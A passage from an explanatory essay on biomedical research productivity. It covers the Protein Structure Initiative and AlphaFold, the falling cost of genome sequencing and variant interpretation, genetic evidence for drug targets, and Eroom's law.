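The centres chose more unusual proteins than other laboratories did. Using a measure devised by the structural biologist Michael Levitt, the panel found that 71% of the protein chains the centres had solved were novel, against 16% elsewhere. Another measure is the share of proteins that belong to a fold or a distantly related group that nobody had seen before. Brenner and Levitt had predicted that careful selection could raise that share to about 40%. Chandonia and Brenner found that it was 16% at the centres and 4% at other laboratories.

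Yet the number of protein families gaining their first structure, which had levelled off at about 20 a month in 1999, remained at that rate in early 2005. Ordinary laboratories were solving fewer of these first structures, and large-scale projects around the world made up the difference. The initiative's centres accounted for about a third of the total. The number of new families did rise by a different measure, based on comparing sequences directly. A 2007 analysis by Levitt, cited in Science, also found that the centres had reversed an earlier decline in novel structures.

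How much credit the centres deserve depends on why the other laboratories did less work on unfamiliar proteins. If they left these proteins alone because the centres were working on them, automation mostly moved the work from those laboratories to the centres. If they had lost interest anyway, the number of new families would have fallen by about a third without the initiative's centres. The panel noted that the two trends coincided, which fits either explanation.

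### The dispute over usefulness

The panel praised the automated pipeline but called the concepts behind the programme "seriously flawed". One reason was the number of protein families. An analysis had sorted more than ten million sequences into about 300,000 groups, of which roughly 10,000 contained a protein of known structure. The initiative had supplied about 15% of those 10,000, or 0.5% of all the groups, and gene sequencing kept adding new groups. The panel also thought that homology models were usually too inaccurate to explain how a protein worked, and that the centres had little incentive to follow up an interesting structure.

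Gregory Petsko, who in the 1990s had warned about making compounds faster than anyone could test them, was harsher. In *An idea whose time has gone* (Petsko, 2007), he argued that solving structures was seldom the slowest step in a good project, because the bottlenecks were usually biochemical. He added that a structure is no help if it is the wrong one. When Novartis developed the leukaemia drug Gleevec, the only known structure of the target showed its open form, but the drug binds to the closed form.

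Jeremy Berg, the director of NIGMS, replied that most of the new families were tiny and that the centres were aiming at large ones, where each structure helps to model many relatives. He said that experiments had assigned a function to about 35% of the initiative's proteins and computer analysis to another 45%. A rough model can still show where a mutation lies, even if it is no use for designing a drug. John Moult, who ran a contest for structure prediction, told Science that the panel had blamed the programme for missing a goal it never had. The plan was to apply existing modelling methods to more proteins, and by one estimate the new structures made over 40,000 additional models possible. *An idea whose time has come* (2007), by members of two European structural biology groups, argued that the programme should continue with better-chosen aims.

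Citation counts mostly support the critics. Chandonia and Brenner compared 104 structures from large-scale projects around the world with 104 from ordinary laboratories. By late 2005, the work behind the projects' structures had a median of four citations, compared with 11.5 for the laboratories' structures. A third of the projects' structures had no published paper.

The contrast was even sharper in the third phase. By June 2017, the four large centres had contributed 1,781 structures, and their papers had 7,447 citations, according to totals derived from the PSI:Biology Network. The GPCR Network, a smaller centre that studied one class of receptors on which many drugs act, had contributed 52 structures, and its papers had 7,423 citations. Citations partly reflect how many people work in a field, and some of those papers may not be about structures. Even so, such a large difference in citations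 per structure strongly suggests that the choice of protein mattered more than the number solved.

Critics also objected to the programme's cost. Petsko calculated that its $60 million a year could pay for 100 to 200 ordinary research grants. Berg told Science that closing the programme would raise the share of his institute's budget going to individual structural biology grants only from about 6.3% to perhaps 6.7%. The third phase moved towards proteins that biologists had asked for, but in September 2013 the National Institutes of Health announced that it would not renew the programme, which ended in July 2015.

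The program's tools remained in use after it ended. The panel criticized the program but found that automated X-ray equipment and software were spreading to other laboratories. At one facility in California, about 75% of users were already collecting data remotely. Michalska and Joachimiak use coronaviruses to show how far the field had come. An international effort produced about 20 structures of SARS proteins from 2003 to 2007, while scientists produced more than 1,200 for the virus behind COVID-19 in little over a year. Much of that increase must be due to the urgency of the pandemic and to cryo-electron microscopy, which needs no crystals.

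### AlphaFold and the delayed return

In 2021, Google DeepMind published AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. It compares the sequence with the many related ones that gene sequencing had found in other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. The program learned to turn such clues into a structure by training on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where the initiative deposited its results.

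Michalska and Joachimiak argue that training on the unusual structures from large-scale projects enormously improved predictions in the 2020 round of Moult's contest, which AlphaFold won. Joachimiak had a stake in this conclusion, and they do not estimate the size of the effect.

Annual deposits in the archive rose from 2,814 in 2001 to 10,819 in 2016. If they grew steadily in between, the archive gained about 109,000 structures over that period, and the initiative contributed 6,900 of them, or roughly 6%.

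That probably understates the initiative's importance. In the 15 years to 2005, almost two-thirds of new structures were of proteins at least 95% identical to one already solved, and a program learning how proteins fold gains little from another near-copy. The initiative's share of novel structures was larger, at about a sixth up to January 2005 by Chandonia and Brenner's counts and about 40% according to Science in 2008. Retraining the program without the initiative's structures would show directly how much worse it did. That test could still overstate the initiative's contribution, because other laboratories might eventually have solved some of the same proteins.

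The initiative also helped researchers measure their progress in predicting structures. In Moult's contest, teams predict structures that nobody has published yet, so the organisers need a steady supply of proteins whose structures someone is about to solve. For several years, most of these came from the initiative. The share of models close enough to the real structure to be informative rose from 60% in 2002 to 80% in 2006.

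The 2007 panel did not foresee this benefit. It saw "no compelling evidence" that more novel structures would decisively improve homology modelling, and it complained that the programme spent too little on computational methods. The panel was right that better methods were needed, but the one that eventually worked also needed a large and varied archive to train on. Anyone judging the initiative when it closed would have missed whatever it contributed to AlphaFold, which came six years later.

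### What a predicted structure leaves to do

When AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure well, a biologist can have a model without making any protein. The model can also supply the missing phases for someone who still wants to do the experiment. David Baker's group had shown in 2007 that some older computer models were good enough for this.

Predicting a structure saves little time compared with the length of a drug project. In 2008, Joachimiak estimated that solving the structure of a hard protein would take two months. Skipping that work would speed up a 13-year project by a factor of 1.01, and skipping the two years that GroEL took would speed it up by a factor of 1.18. A prediction is worth much more when nobody could have obtained the structure at all, as was true of most of the proteins NESG cloned. In those cases, its value depends on what people can do with it.

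To test compounds on a protein, a laboratory usually still has to make it. NESG got soluble protein from 1,759 of the 3,260 human cancer proteins it cloned. Perfect predictions for the other 1,501 would not have put any protein into a test well. (Screening needs less protein than crystallography and can use other kinds of cells, so fewer than 1,501 would really be out of reach.)

A correct structure also may not reveal what a protein does. By Berg's figures, about a fifth of the initiative's proteins had a structure but no assigned function. Many proteins work by changing shape, joining other proteins or binding small molecules, and the NIGMS panel warned that the structure of an isolated protein does not reliably predict these changes. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins bind to many other molecules, but a single predicted structure can be the wrong one for designing a drug,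 as the open form was for Gleevec.

A structure also cannot show that blocking the protein will help a patient. For example, the shape of a bacterial enzyme does not show whether a compound can get into the bacterium. Difficulty getting compounds into bacteria hampered GSK's search for antibiotics.

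## The fall in the cost of reading genomes, from 2001

Genetics can sometimes show whether blocking a protein will help a patient, which the protein's structure can't. If people born without a working version of a gene rarely get a certain disease, a drug that blocks that gene's protein might protect other people from it. To find such people, researchers have to read DNA, which has become cheaper faster than almost any other research step.

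In June 2000, when scientists announced a first draft of the human genome, President Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Diagnosis has come closest to fulfilling that promise, because a doctor can sometimes act on a patient's DNA sequence within weeks, whereas a new treatment has to go through all the stages of drug development before patients can benefit.

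### From $95 million to a few hundred dollars

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, and a genome is an organism's full set of DNA. One copy of the human genome has about three billion bases. The Human Genome Project, an international public effort, finished reading one in 2003. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that this first sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The better-known figure of $2.7 billion is everything the US spent on the project, including maps, ethics research and the genomes of other species.

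The institute has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds since 2001. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give the full series, which has three distinct periods:

| Period | Cost per genome | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 13-fold |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 923-fold |
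| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $562 | 14-fold |

Copies of the data differ slightly in their final figures. Komadina, in *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*, gives $525 for 2022. By either figure, the cost of reading a genome fell at least 170,000-fold in about two decades.

Few people predicted how fast the cost of sequencing a human genome would fall after 2006. When Mardis published *Anticipating the $1,000 genome* that year, the National Human Genome Research Institute estimated the cost at about $11.5 million. Five years later, its estimate was about $10,500.

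For most of the series nobody sequenced a human genome at the stated cost. Until 2009 the centres worked mainly on other things, such as the chicken, the honeybee and the sea urchin. The institute took what they spent per million bases and calculated what a human genome would have cost:

cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

Coverage is the average number of times the machines read each base.

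### Millions of fragments at a time

No machine at the time could read a human chromosome from end to end, so laboratories broke the DNA into fragments, read the fragments, and used a computer to put the results, called reads, back in order.

Until 2007 the centres used a method that Frederick Sanger invented in the 1970s. A chemist makes many copies of one fragment, but each copy stops growing at a random point and ends in a dye whose colour identifies its last base. A machine sorts the copies by length in a thin tube, and the order of the colours gives the sequence. Each tube handles one fragment at a time, so a laboratory needed roughly twice as many tubes to read twice as many fragments.

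The break in January 2008 came when the centres began to report costs from machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023) describes the usual version, in which a technician spreads short single strands of DNA over a glass surface called a flow cell. The machine attaches a colour-coded tag to one base of every fragment, records all the colours together with a camera, and moves on to the next base. After 150 rounds it has read 150 bases of every fragment. A billion fragments take the same number of rounds as a million, so denser flow cells raise throughput without making each run much longer.

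The new machines produced much shorter reads, which offset much of the saving. Sanger machines read 500 to 600 bases at a time, while the early machines of the main new type read 75 to 150. Short reads are harder to put in order, so the institute raised its assumed coverage from 6-fold to 30-fold. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of a million bases fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15, but the cost per genome fell only 5.3-fold because each genome needed five times as many bases.

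Prices have kept falling since the institute's series ended. Illumina leads the market, and its *Leadership perspectives* (2025) puts the price of a genome on its machines at around $200. In 2026, Element Biosciences announced a $689,000 machine that it says can sequence a genome for $100. Ultima Genomics (2026) claims a price of $60 at the usual 30-fold coverage.

These are sellers' claims, and a price this low probably covers only the chemicals and other supplies for each run. Ultima Genomics charges $1.25 million for its fastest machine, which it says can read more than 60,000 genomes a year. If a laboratory reads that many and spreads the purchase over three years, as the NHGRI figures do, the machine adds about $7 to the cost of each genome. At a hospital that reads only 2,000 a year, it would add $208.

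### Costs outside the machine

NHGRI's curve of sequencing costs includes labour, chemicals, machines and overheads, according to its *Cost Categories*. It excludes quality checks, fitting reads together, finding variants (places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence) and interpreting the results. Private claims could cover even fewer costs. In Bio-IT World's *The Road to the $1,000 Genome* (2010), David Dooling of Washington University pointed out that the cost of the Human Genome Project had included staff, instruments and computing, while the "$1,000 genome" included only flow cells and chemicals.

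Around 2010, geneticists began to worry that a $1,000 genome would need $100,000 of analysis. A difficult case could require work from pathologists, geneticists, programmers and counsellors, and cheaper sequencing did not reduce their hours. A blog post, *congratulations on reaching the 1000 genome* (2012), called it "preposterous" to expect analysis to cost that much in ordinary medicine. It argued that people were confusing research, where scientists try to learn something new about a disease, with clinical analysis, where they apply what is known.

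The blog post was more accurate about routine tests. Human Longevity (2026) sells a genome for $599, including a report written with AI that covers more than 10,000 variants. Checking a genome against an existing list of variants is cheap. For patients who need specialists, though, the Genetic Literacy Project reports that interpretation and counselling often cost several thousand dollars, which insurers don't always pay.

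Amdahl's law applies to the total cost of a genome test. Suppose interpretation and counselling cost $3,000. When sequencing cost $10,000, in about 2012, the whole test cost $13,000. With sequencing at $200 it costs $3,200, and at $60 it costs $3,060. The latest price cut, from $200 to $60, reduces the cost of sequencing by 70% but the cost of the whole test by only about 4%.

### From reads to a diagnosis

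Sequencing a human genome at a coverage of 30, with reads of 150 bases, produces about 600 million reads. A program aligns each read by finding the place in the reference sequence that it matches best. Some reads match several places equally well because parts of the genome are nearly identical, so variants in those parts are easy to miss.

The program then lists the variants. This is difficult because everyone inherits one copy of the genome from each parent, and the two differ. If only six reads cover a position, there is a 3% chance that all six come from the same parent's copy, in which case the program misses any variant found only in the other copy. With 30 reads, the chance is about one in 500 million.

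A typical person has four to five million variants, nearly all of them harmless. Geneticists looking for the cause of a rare disease therefore spend most of their effort ruling variants out. They discard any that are common in healthy people, because a common variant can't explain a very rare disease. They usually concentrate on those that change a protein, and check whether healthy relatives carry the same ones. Many laboratories read only the exome, the 1.5% or so of the genome that codes for proteins.

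Nicholas Volker's case, summarised in slides by Davies on the institute's website, was an early success. The boy, born in 2004, had a severe inflammatory disease of the intestine. He had more than 100 operations, and his care had cost more than $1 million. His doctors had his exome read for about $75,000. It contained 16,000 variants, which one person would have needed eight years to examine at an hour each. The team filtered these down to a single change in a gene called XIAP, which pointed to a disorder of the immune system, and doctors treated him with a bone marrow transplant.

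In this case, the sequence led directly to an existing treatment. The same slides describe a contest in which 30 teams interpreted the genomes of three patients at Boston Children's Hospital. The contest ended an 11-year search for the cause of one boy's muscle disease. Knowing the cause is a real gain for a family even without a cure, but a hospital cannot routinely have 30 teams interpret the genomes of three patients.

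Sequencing also reveals unexpected health risks. Several studies cited by Genetic Literacy Project found that nearly 12% of healthy people who have their genome sequenced carry a variant linked to a disease that doctors can monitor, treat or prevent.

Many other variants remain unexplained. Laboratories sort variants into five classes, from benign to pathogenic (disease-causing), with "uncertain significance" in the middle. For example, if one in ten variants of a certain kind causes disease, the odds that a given one is harmful are 1 to 9. If an experiment on cells then gives a result 20 times as likely for a harmful variant as for a harmless one, the odds become 20 to 9, a probability of 69%. Laboratories generally want about 90% before they call a variant "likely pathogenic", so this one remains uncertain, and doctors shouldn't base treatment on it. If independent evidence, perhaps from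 relatives with the same disease, multiplies the odds by another five, the probability reaches 92%.

Experiments and family studies that test whether a variant is dangerous take months, while a sequencing machine can find thousands of new variants in a day. Cheap sequencing does help rule out some variants, because large databases of healthy people show which ones are too common to be dangerous, but it can't help much with a variant that only one family carries.

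Fast genome reading has helped most directly with infectious disease. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 in January 2020, and within days the American company Moderna had chosen the sequence for its vaccine. The vaccine still needed about 11 months of trials and preparation before US regulators authorised it, which was extraordinarily quick. Laboratories around the world later tracked new strains by reading the virus's genome from patients' samples.

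### AI models that predict a variant's effect

Software may be able to take over some of the work of interpretation. Two models released in 2025 approach it differently. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, learned from the genomes of many species to predict the next base in a sequence. To judge a variant, a researcher compares how probable the model finds the DNA with and without it:

score = log P(sequence with variant) − log P(reference sequence)

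A strongly negative score means the variant breaks a pattern evolution has tended to preserve, which suggests it may be harmful. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, takes up to a million bases and predicts laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene will be in a given type of cell. A researcher runs it twice, with and without the variant, and compares the predictions. Researchers can use it on the 98% of the genome outside the exome, where variants are hardest to interpret.

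Commercial products are following. In October 2026, Illumina gave researchers early access to software that ranks a patient's variants using Illumina's own AI models. Human Longevity automatically re-analyses its clients' genomes as new findings appear, which could eventually resolve some uncertain results without another test.

A good ranking saves time, since a geneticist who finds the right variant among the top ten doesn't have to investigate thousands of others. But the ranking doesn't establish that the variant causes the disease. In the example above, a prediction that multiplied the odds by five would raise the probability from 10% to only 36%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the prediction is independent of the other evidence, and a model trained on earlier classifications partly reproduces the judgements of the people who made them. Even a correct prediction that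 a gene's activity will change does not show whether that change makes anyone ill.

### Why a statistical link rarely identifies the gene

Most common diseases, such as diabetes and heart disease, don't come from a single faulty gene. Researchers investigate them with genome-wide association studies, which compare variants across the genome in people with and without a disease.

Suppose a study compares 10,000 patients with 10,000 healthy people. Everyone has two copies of each position in the genome, so each group has 20,000 copies. A certain variant appears on 33% of the patients' copies and 30% of the healthy group's. If the variant had nothing to do with the disease, a difference this large would appear by chance about once in ten billion tries. With only 1,000 people in each group, it would appear by chance about once in 25 tries, so a study that tested a million variants and accepted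 differences this large would find about 40,000 false links. Researchers therefore accept a link only when the probability of a chance result this large is below 0.05 divided by a million, or 5 in 100 million, and they need very large groups to reach that level.

Most of these studies depend little on cheap sequencing. They use chips that check several hundred thousand known positions in each person's DNA, and they infer many of the others statistically. The chips do depend on the reference genome and on later surveys of genetic differences between people.

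A statistical link between a variant and a disease shows only roughly where in the genome the cause lies. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so dozens of neighbouring variants tend to occur together and show nearly the same difference in frequency between patients and healthy people. Any of them might be the cause. Most lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, where they probably affect how active some gene is, though not necessarily the nearest one. The effect may also occur only in certain cells, or only before birth.

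In 2007, researchers found a strong link between obesity and variants inside a gene called FTO, and many laboratories set out to learn how FTO affects weight. In 2014, another group showed that the DNA around those variants makes contact with a different gene, IRX3, about half a million bases away. Working out which gene mattered took years of experiments on cells and mice, and faster sequencing could not have replaced those experiments.

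### PCSK9 and sickle-cell disease

The standard success story of genetics in drug development is PCSK9, a protein that reduces the liver's ability to clear LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, from the blood. In 2003, French researchers found that altered versions of its gene caused very high cholesterol in certain families. Helen Hobbs and Jonathan Cohen in Dallas then looked for the opposite effect, and reported in 2005 and 2006 that people with a disabled copy of the gene had low cholesterol and much less heart disease. US regulators approved two drugs that block the protein in 2015.

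Getting from the PCSK9 gene to a drug took 12 years, hardly faster than the usual 13 or more. The genetics gave researchers confidence in the drug, because people with the disabled gene had in effect been taking it since birth and were healthy. The biology was also unusually convenient, because PCSK9 circulates in the blood, where an antibody can reach it, and a trial can measure cholesterol within weeks. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a review of genetic methods, calls this success an outlier. It also came too early to owe much to cheap genomes. The French team had found the gene by studying families, and in 2003 the institute still estimated the cost of a genome at more than $40 million.

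In 1949, Linus Pauling and his colleagues showed that patients with sickle-cell disease have an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. By 1957, Vernon Ingram had traced the difference to a single amino acid. Although few diseases have a simpler cause, US regulators approved the first gene therapies for it only in December 2023, 66 years after Ingram's result. In the meantime, bone marrow from matching donors cured some patients, and a drug called hydroxyurea made painful attacks less frequent.

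Knowing the mutation was not enough, because nobody could safely change a gene in the cells that make blood. Learning to do so took decades of work on stem cells and tools for cutting DNA. With Casgevy, one of the two therapies approved in 2023, doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them, destroy the remaining marrow with chemotherapy and return the edited cells.

Casgevy leaves the sickle-cell mutation in place and reduces the activity of another gene, BCL11A, so that the body resumes making fetal haemoglobin, the form it made before birth, which works normally. Association studies had linked BCL11A to fetal haemoglobin in 2007 and 2008. Modern genetics had therefore found a better place to intervene, but the therapy still took another 15 years.

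### Drug programmes with genetic support

*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much genetics helps drug development on average. Drug mechanisms were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when there was human genetic evidence that the drug's target plays a part in the disease. The advantage was larger when researchers were more confident about which gene was responsible, but it hardly depended on how strongly the variant affected people.

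The second finding makes sense, because a drug can have a much larger effect than a common variant. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol a great deal, although common variants near the gene for the protein they block change it only slightly.

A 2.6-fold improvement is larger than faster synthesis or screening could plausibly have achieved. If Chancellor's average success rate of 6.7% were the rate without genetic support, programmes with genetic support would succeed 17% of the time, and about six would have to enter Phase I for each approval, instead of 15.

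Part of the association may be due to reverse causation. *Human genetics as a model for target validation*, a review of genetics in diabetes research, warns that a successful drug may prompt geneticists to study its target. It reports an earlier analysis in which only 2% of drug mechanisms at the preclinical stage had genetic support, compared with 8.2% of those behind approved drugs. Genome-wide studies should be less affected because they search all genes alike. Support from these studies alone still raised the success rate 1.8-fold.

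King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for diseases caused by a single gene. But most of the evidence that genetic support helps is retrospective, and many of the drugs it covers did not begin with genetics. A company that picks new targets from a list of genetic associations may see less than a 2.6-fold improvement in its success rate, especially if it is wrong about which gene is responsible.

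The effect on the whole industry also depends on how many programmes have this support. If a share s of them do, the average success rate is 1 + 1.6s times what it would be with none. At 10% support, the average success rate is 16% higher. Doubling the share to 20% would raise it by another 14%, but companies would first have to identify the genes behind enough of the associations they already have.

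## Eroom's law: the 2012 diagnosis and what has happened since

By 2010, drug companies could make and test compounds far faster than in 1950, and they had begun to use human genetics to choose targets. Yet the number of new drugs per dollar had fallen about 80-fold over those 60 years, according to a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and three colleagues. They named this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards) in the paper, which also estimated the gains in synthesis and screening. Automating the early stages did not prevent the decline. It is much harder to tell whether automation made it worse, and only one of the four causes they proposed involves automation.

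### How the series was built

Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, reports that approvals bounced around between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010, so nearly all of the fall in drugs per dollar comes from higher spending. Spending must have grown by about 8% a year after inflation to halve the ratio every nine years. (Halving exactly every nine years for 60 years gives a 102-fold fall, which is probably why Scannell's later work speaks of a hundredfold decline. An 80-fold fall means halving every nine and a half years.)

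The spending figures came from PhRMA, the American drug makers' trade association, and covered only its members, while the approvals included drugs from every company. Small biotechnology firms outside the association did a growing share of the research, so the figures probably understate recent spending, and approvals per dollar may have fallen more steeply than reported.

Adjusting for general inflation also leaves out changes in the cost of researchers, which Bloom and colleagues corrected for in their study of Moore's law. If researchers' wages rose 1.5% a year faster than prices, that alone would account for a 2.4-fold fall in new drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar over 60 years, even if each researcher was as productive as before.

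Because drugs take years to develop, a drug approved in 2010 was paid for mostly from earlier, smaller budgets. Dividing 2010 approvals by that year's spending therefore makes each drug look too expensive, by a factor of 1.7 if spending grows 8% a year and the delay averages seven years. While growth is steady, the error is the same every year, so it doesn't affect the rate of decline. It becomes a problem only when spending growth changes, because the ratio of approvals to spending can then rise or fall even if research productivity hasn't changed.

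The measure's most serious weakness is that it counts every drug equally, whether it is the first treatment for a deadly disease or the fifth drug of its kind. A modern approval also requires far more evidence than one from the 1950s. Companies' profits suggest that these differences matter a great deal. If the number of drugs per dollar halved every nine years, it fell about 22-fold from 1960 to 2000. Yet the industry's financial returns on research stayed high and fairly stable until around 2000, according to Scannell in Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. Each drug was earning much more money. Part of the increase came from higher prices rather than better medicine, so profits don't measure health benefits either.

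### The four causes and the low-hanging fruit

Scannell and his co-authors called their first cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. A songwriter would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles, the whole Beatles catalogue was free and nobody ever tired of it. Drug companies are in roughly this position. When a drug's patent expires, other firms sell it as a generic, often for about a tenth of the price, and it works as well as before. Generics have grown from a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now. A new antidepressant has to improve on all the old ones to be worth its price, so companies move to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where nothing has worked well.

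The "cautious regulator" problem goes back to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. The rules became stricter after later scandals, and regulators rarely loosened them. Scannell told Lubroth that he might now rename this cause, because regulators probably reflect what society expects. Few people would want to go back to 1950, when doctors could treat patients as "experimental material".

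The "throw money at it" tendency is the habit of meeting every problem with more staff and bigger budgets. Companies could afford it because research had been so profitable, and a large budget also signalled status. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but by the time of Scannell's essay it spent more on research than it made in profit.

Only the "basic research–brute force bias" concerns automation. This is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening improve a compound's chance of being safe and effective in people. The bias does harm if it leads companies to abandon a slower method that worked better. Brian Warrington, a chemist who co-wrote the 2012 paper, had worked in the early 1970s on drugs that reduce stomach acid. As Scannell recalls, the team did some of its testing in living animals, which showed a compound's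 benefits and faults together, as Ehrlich's rabbits had. Researchers on early target-based projects instead looked for the compound that bound most strongly to the target, and often discovered its faults too late to fix them.

The 2012 paper gave less weight to a popular fifth explanation, that companies have already picked the "low-hanging fruit", the drugs that were easiest to discover. This differs from the Beatles problem, in which existing drugs make new ones less valuable, however easy the new ones are to find. The low-hanging-fruit explanation can also be circular, since any discovery looks easy once somebody has made it. Chemists and biologists also still have plenty of new molecules and targets to try.

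Scannell has since moved some way towards this explanation. In his OECD essay, he lists the exhaustion of opportunities as one of two broad classes of cause, and argues that cheap generics have pushed research into diseases that may be inherently hard to treat. This is close to saying that the easily treated diseases already have good drugs, even if many drug targets remain.

### Whether drugs fail more often than they used to

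The case against brute force rests partly on clinical success rates, which the 2012 paper described as roughly constant for 50 years. If the new tools had picked better candidates, a larger share should have passed their trials. Scannell and Bosley (2016) wrote in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that candidates were more likely to fail than in the 1970s. The decade averages that Filipova and colleagues compiled are consistent with both claims, although the two seem to conflict. The last column below is derived from those averages.

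| Decade | Estimates | Average failure rate | Range | Candidates per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s (from 1963) | 14 | 89.7% | 77–98.2% | 9.7 |
| 1970s | 14 | 80.8% | 70–89.3% | 5.2 |
| 1980s | 8 | 79.5% | 68.8–84.8% | 4.9 |
| 1990s | 5 | 88.1% | 81–97.6% | 8.4 |
| 2000s | 11 | 90.7% | 86.2–95% | 10.8 |
| 2010s (to 2017) | 8 | 90.8% | 78.3–94% | 10.9 |

The success rate has hardly changed since the 1960s but has halved since the 1970s. The worst figure in the table, a 98.2% failure rate among 333 compounds from US companies, covers 1963 to 1966. The requirement that companies prove their drugs worked was new then, so the 1960s may be an unusually bad starting point.

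The older figures are also weak. They come mostly from company surveys, which often covered fewer than 100 candidates and seldom more than 300. Even for the 1990s, when better databases existed, two sources used by Filipova and colleagues give success rates of 11% and 19%, though they cover nearly the same years at different companies. That gap is almost as large as the whole decline since the 1970s. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that earlier estimates relied on fairly small samples from databases curated by the drug industry, which may not have been representative. Their own sample had 21,143 compounds, but it begins in 2000, so it can't settle what happened before then.

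The success rate may therefore have halved since the 1970s. A large increase would be very hard to reconcile with these data. The average success rate was about 20% in 1980 and has been nearer 10% since, and most of the automation described in the earlier sections arrived during that later period.

### How much each cause could explain

Scannell argues that a good explanation has to account for the size of the decline and for its steadiness. Splitting the cost of an approval into two parts helps with the size:

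cost per approval = spending per candidate that enters trials × candidates per approval

A halving of approvals per dollar every nine years implies that the cost per approval rose 32-fold from 1965 to 2010. Over roughly the same period, the number of candidates per approval rose only 1.1-fold, from 9.7 to 10.9, so spending per candidate must have risen about 29-fold. Failed candidates account for more of the increase if the period starts in 1975, because the cost per approval then rose 15-fold while the number of candidates per approval doubled. Even so, spending per candidate rose about sevenfold.

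The Beatles problem could produce an increase of this size by making trials larger. The number of patients needed in each group of a trial is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who recover on each treatment, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. Suppose 20% of patients recover without treatment and 60% recover on the first good drug. About 20 patients per group are enough to show that it works. A later drug that helps 65% of patients has to show that it beats 60%, which takes about 1,470 patients per group, or 75 times as many.

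Companies often avoid such a contest by choosing a disease without a good drug, or by adding the new drug to the old one and comparing the combination with the old one alone. The 75-fold figure therefore illustrates how severe the problem can get and is not an estimate for the industry. But the explanation accounts for the steadiness of the decline, because the stock of generics grows a little every year.

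Regulation explains the timing of the decline less well. A single law passed in 1962 would have caused one drop, but in the 2012 paper's data the rate of decline was broadly similar in each decade. Regulation would have had to tighten continually to produce that pattern. Approvals rose briefly in the mid-1990s when the FDA cleared a backlog of applications, but the decline then resumed.

These causes are also hard to separate from the habit of throwing money at problems. A company might run a trial with 3,000 patients because the regulator wants more safety data, because the existing generic is good, and because last year's profits can pay for it. The trial might have been smaller if any one of these reasons were absent, so their effects can't simply be added together.

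A rough calculation puts an upper limit on how much brute force raised the cost of an approval. Suppose that a third of research budgets goes on work before human trials, and that by 2010 all of it was wasted. Eliminating that spending would lower the cost of an approval 1.5-fold. Suppose also that the move to targets and robots caused the entire halving of success rates since the 1970s, which would double the cost. Together these assumptions account for about a threefold rise out of a 15-fold rise, so nearly a fivefold rise still needs another explanation. The assumptions are deliberately harsh, since some of the drugs approved in those years came from this work.

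That limits how much harm automation could have done, but not how much benefit it failed to bring. With perfect selection, the industry would have needed one candidate per approval instead of 11, and better tools were supposed to move it at least part of the way there. The brute-force bias is best read as explaining why the other causes met so little resistance. The 80-fold fall does not measure how badly automation failed, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

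### The end of the decline around 2010

The law held from 1950 to 2010 but not afterwards. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in 2020 that the number of drugs per dollar had begun to rise modestly. Scannell more recently told Lubroth in an interview that it has "bumped around flat". Approvals have roughly doubled since 2010, so if the ratio is flat, real spending has roughly doubled too.

Drug approvals now run at about 50 a year, about twice the number before 2010. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, a Century of Bio blog post, argues that the decline has continued and that approvals have not meaningfully increased from that level. But if the old trend had lasted until 2025, drugs per dollar would have fallen another threefold, so even a flat line is considerably better than what the 2012 paper implied.

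Scannell links the change to genetics and rare diseases. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can find the patients who have it and build a laboratory model with the same fault. Tests on that model are then more likely to predict what will happen in people. Modern genetics has been much less useful for common diseases. If this explanation is right, cheap DNA sequencing did eventually help the whole process, for diseases whose causes biologists already understood well enough to use.

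The gain is smaller when measured in patients. As companies turned to rare diseases, the number of people eligible for each new drug fell. If approvals double while the average drug suits half as many people, the total number of people with a new treatment does not change. The shift to rare diseases may also have raised the number of approvals for reasons unrelated to better science, such as smaller trials and high prices.

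Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020), in *The endless frontier*, looked for an improvement in the research itself, using the histories of about 50,000 projects, each covering one compound for one disease. They found that projects entering a phase between 2010 and 2013 failed less often than those in the previous decade, and that companies had become quicker to drop projects. In the early stages, the significant improvements were mainly in cancer research. But failure remained more common than in the 1990s, and the improvement in Phase III, the most expensive stage, was too small to rule out chance.

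The study generally counts a project as a failure unless it reaches the next stage within four years. A trial programme that succeeded after five years would therefore count as a failure, and faster trials would raise the measured success rate even if the drugs were no better. The study also ends too early to show whether the improvement lasted. Chancellor's later figures, in which the overall success rate fell to 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, suggest that it did not.

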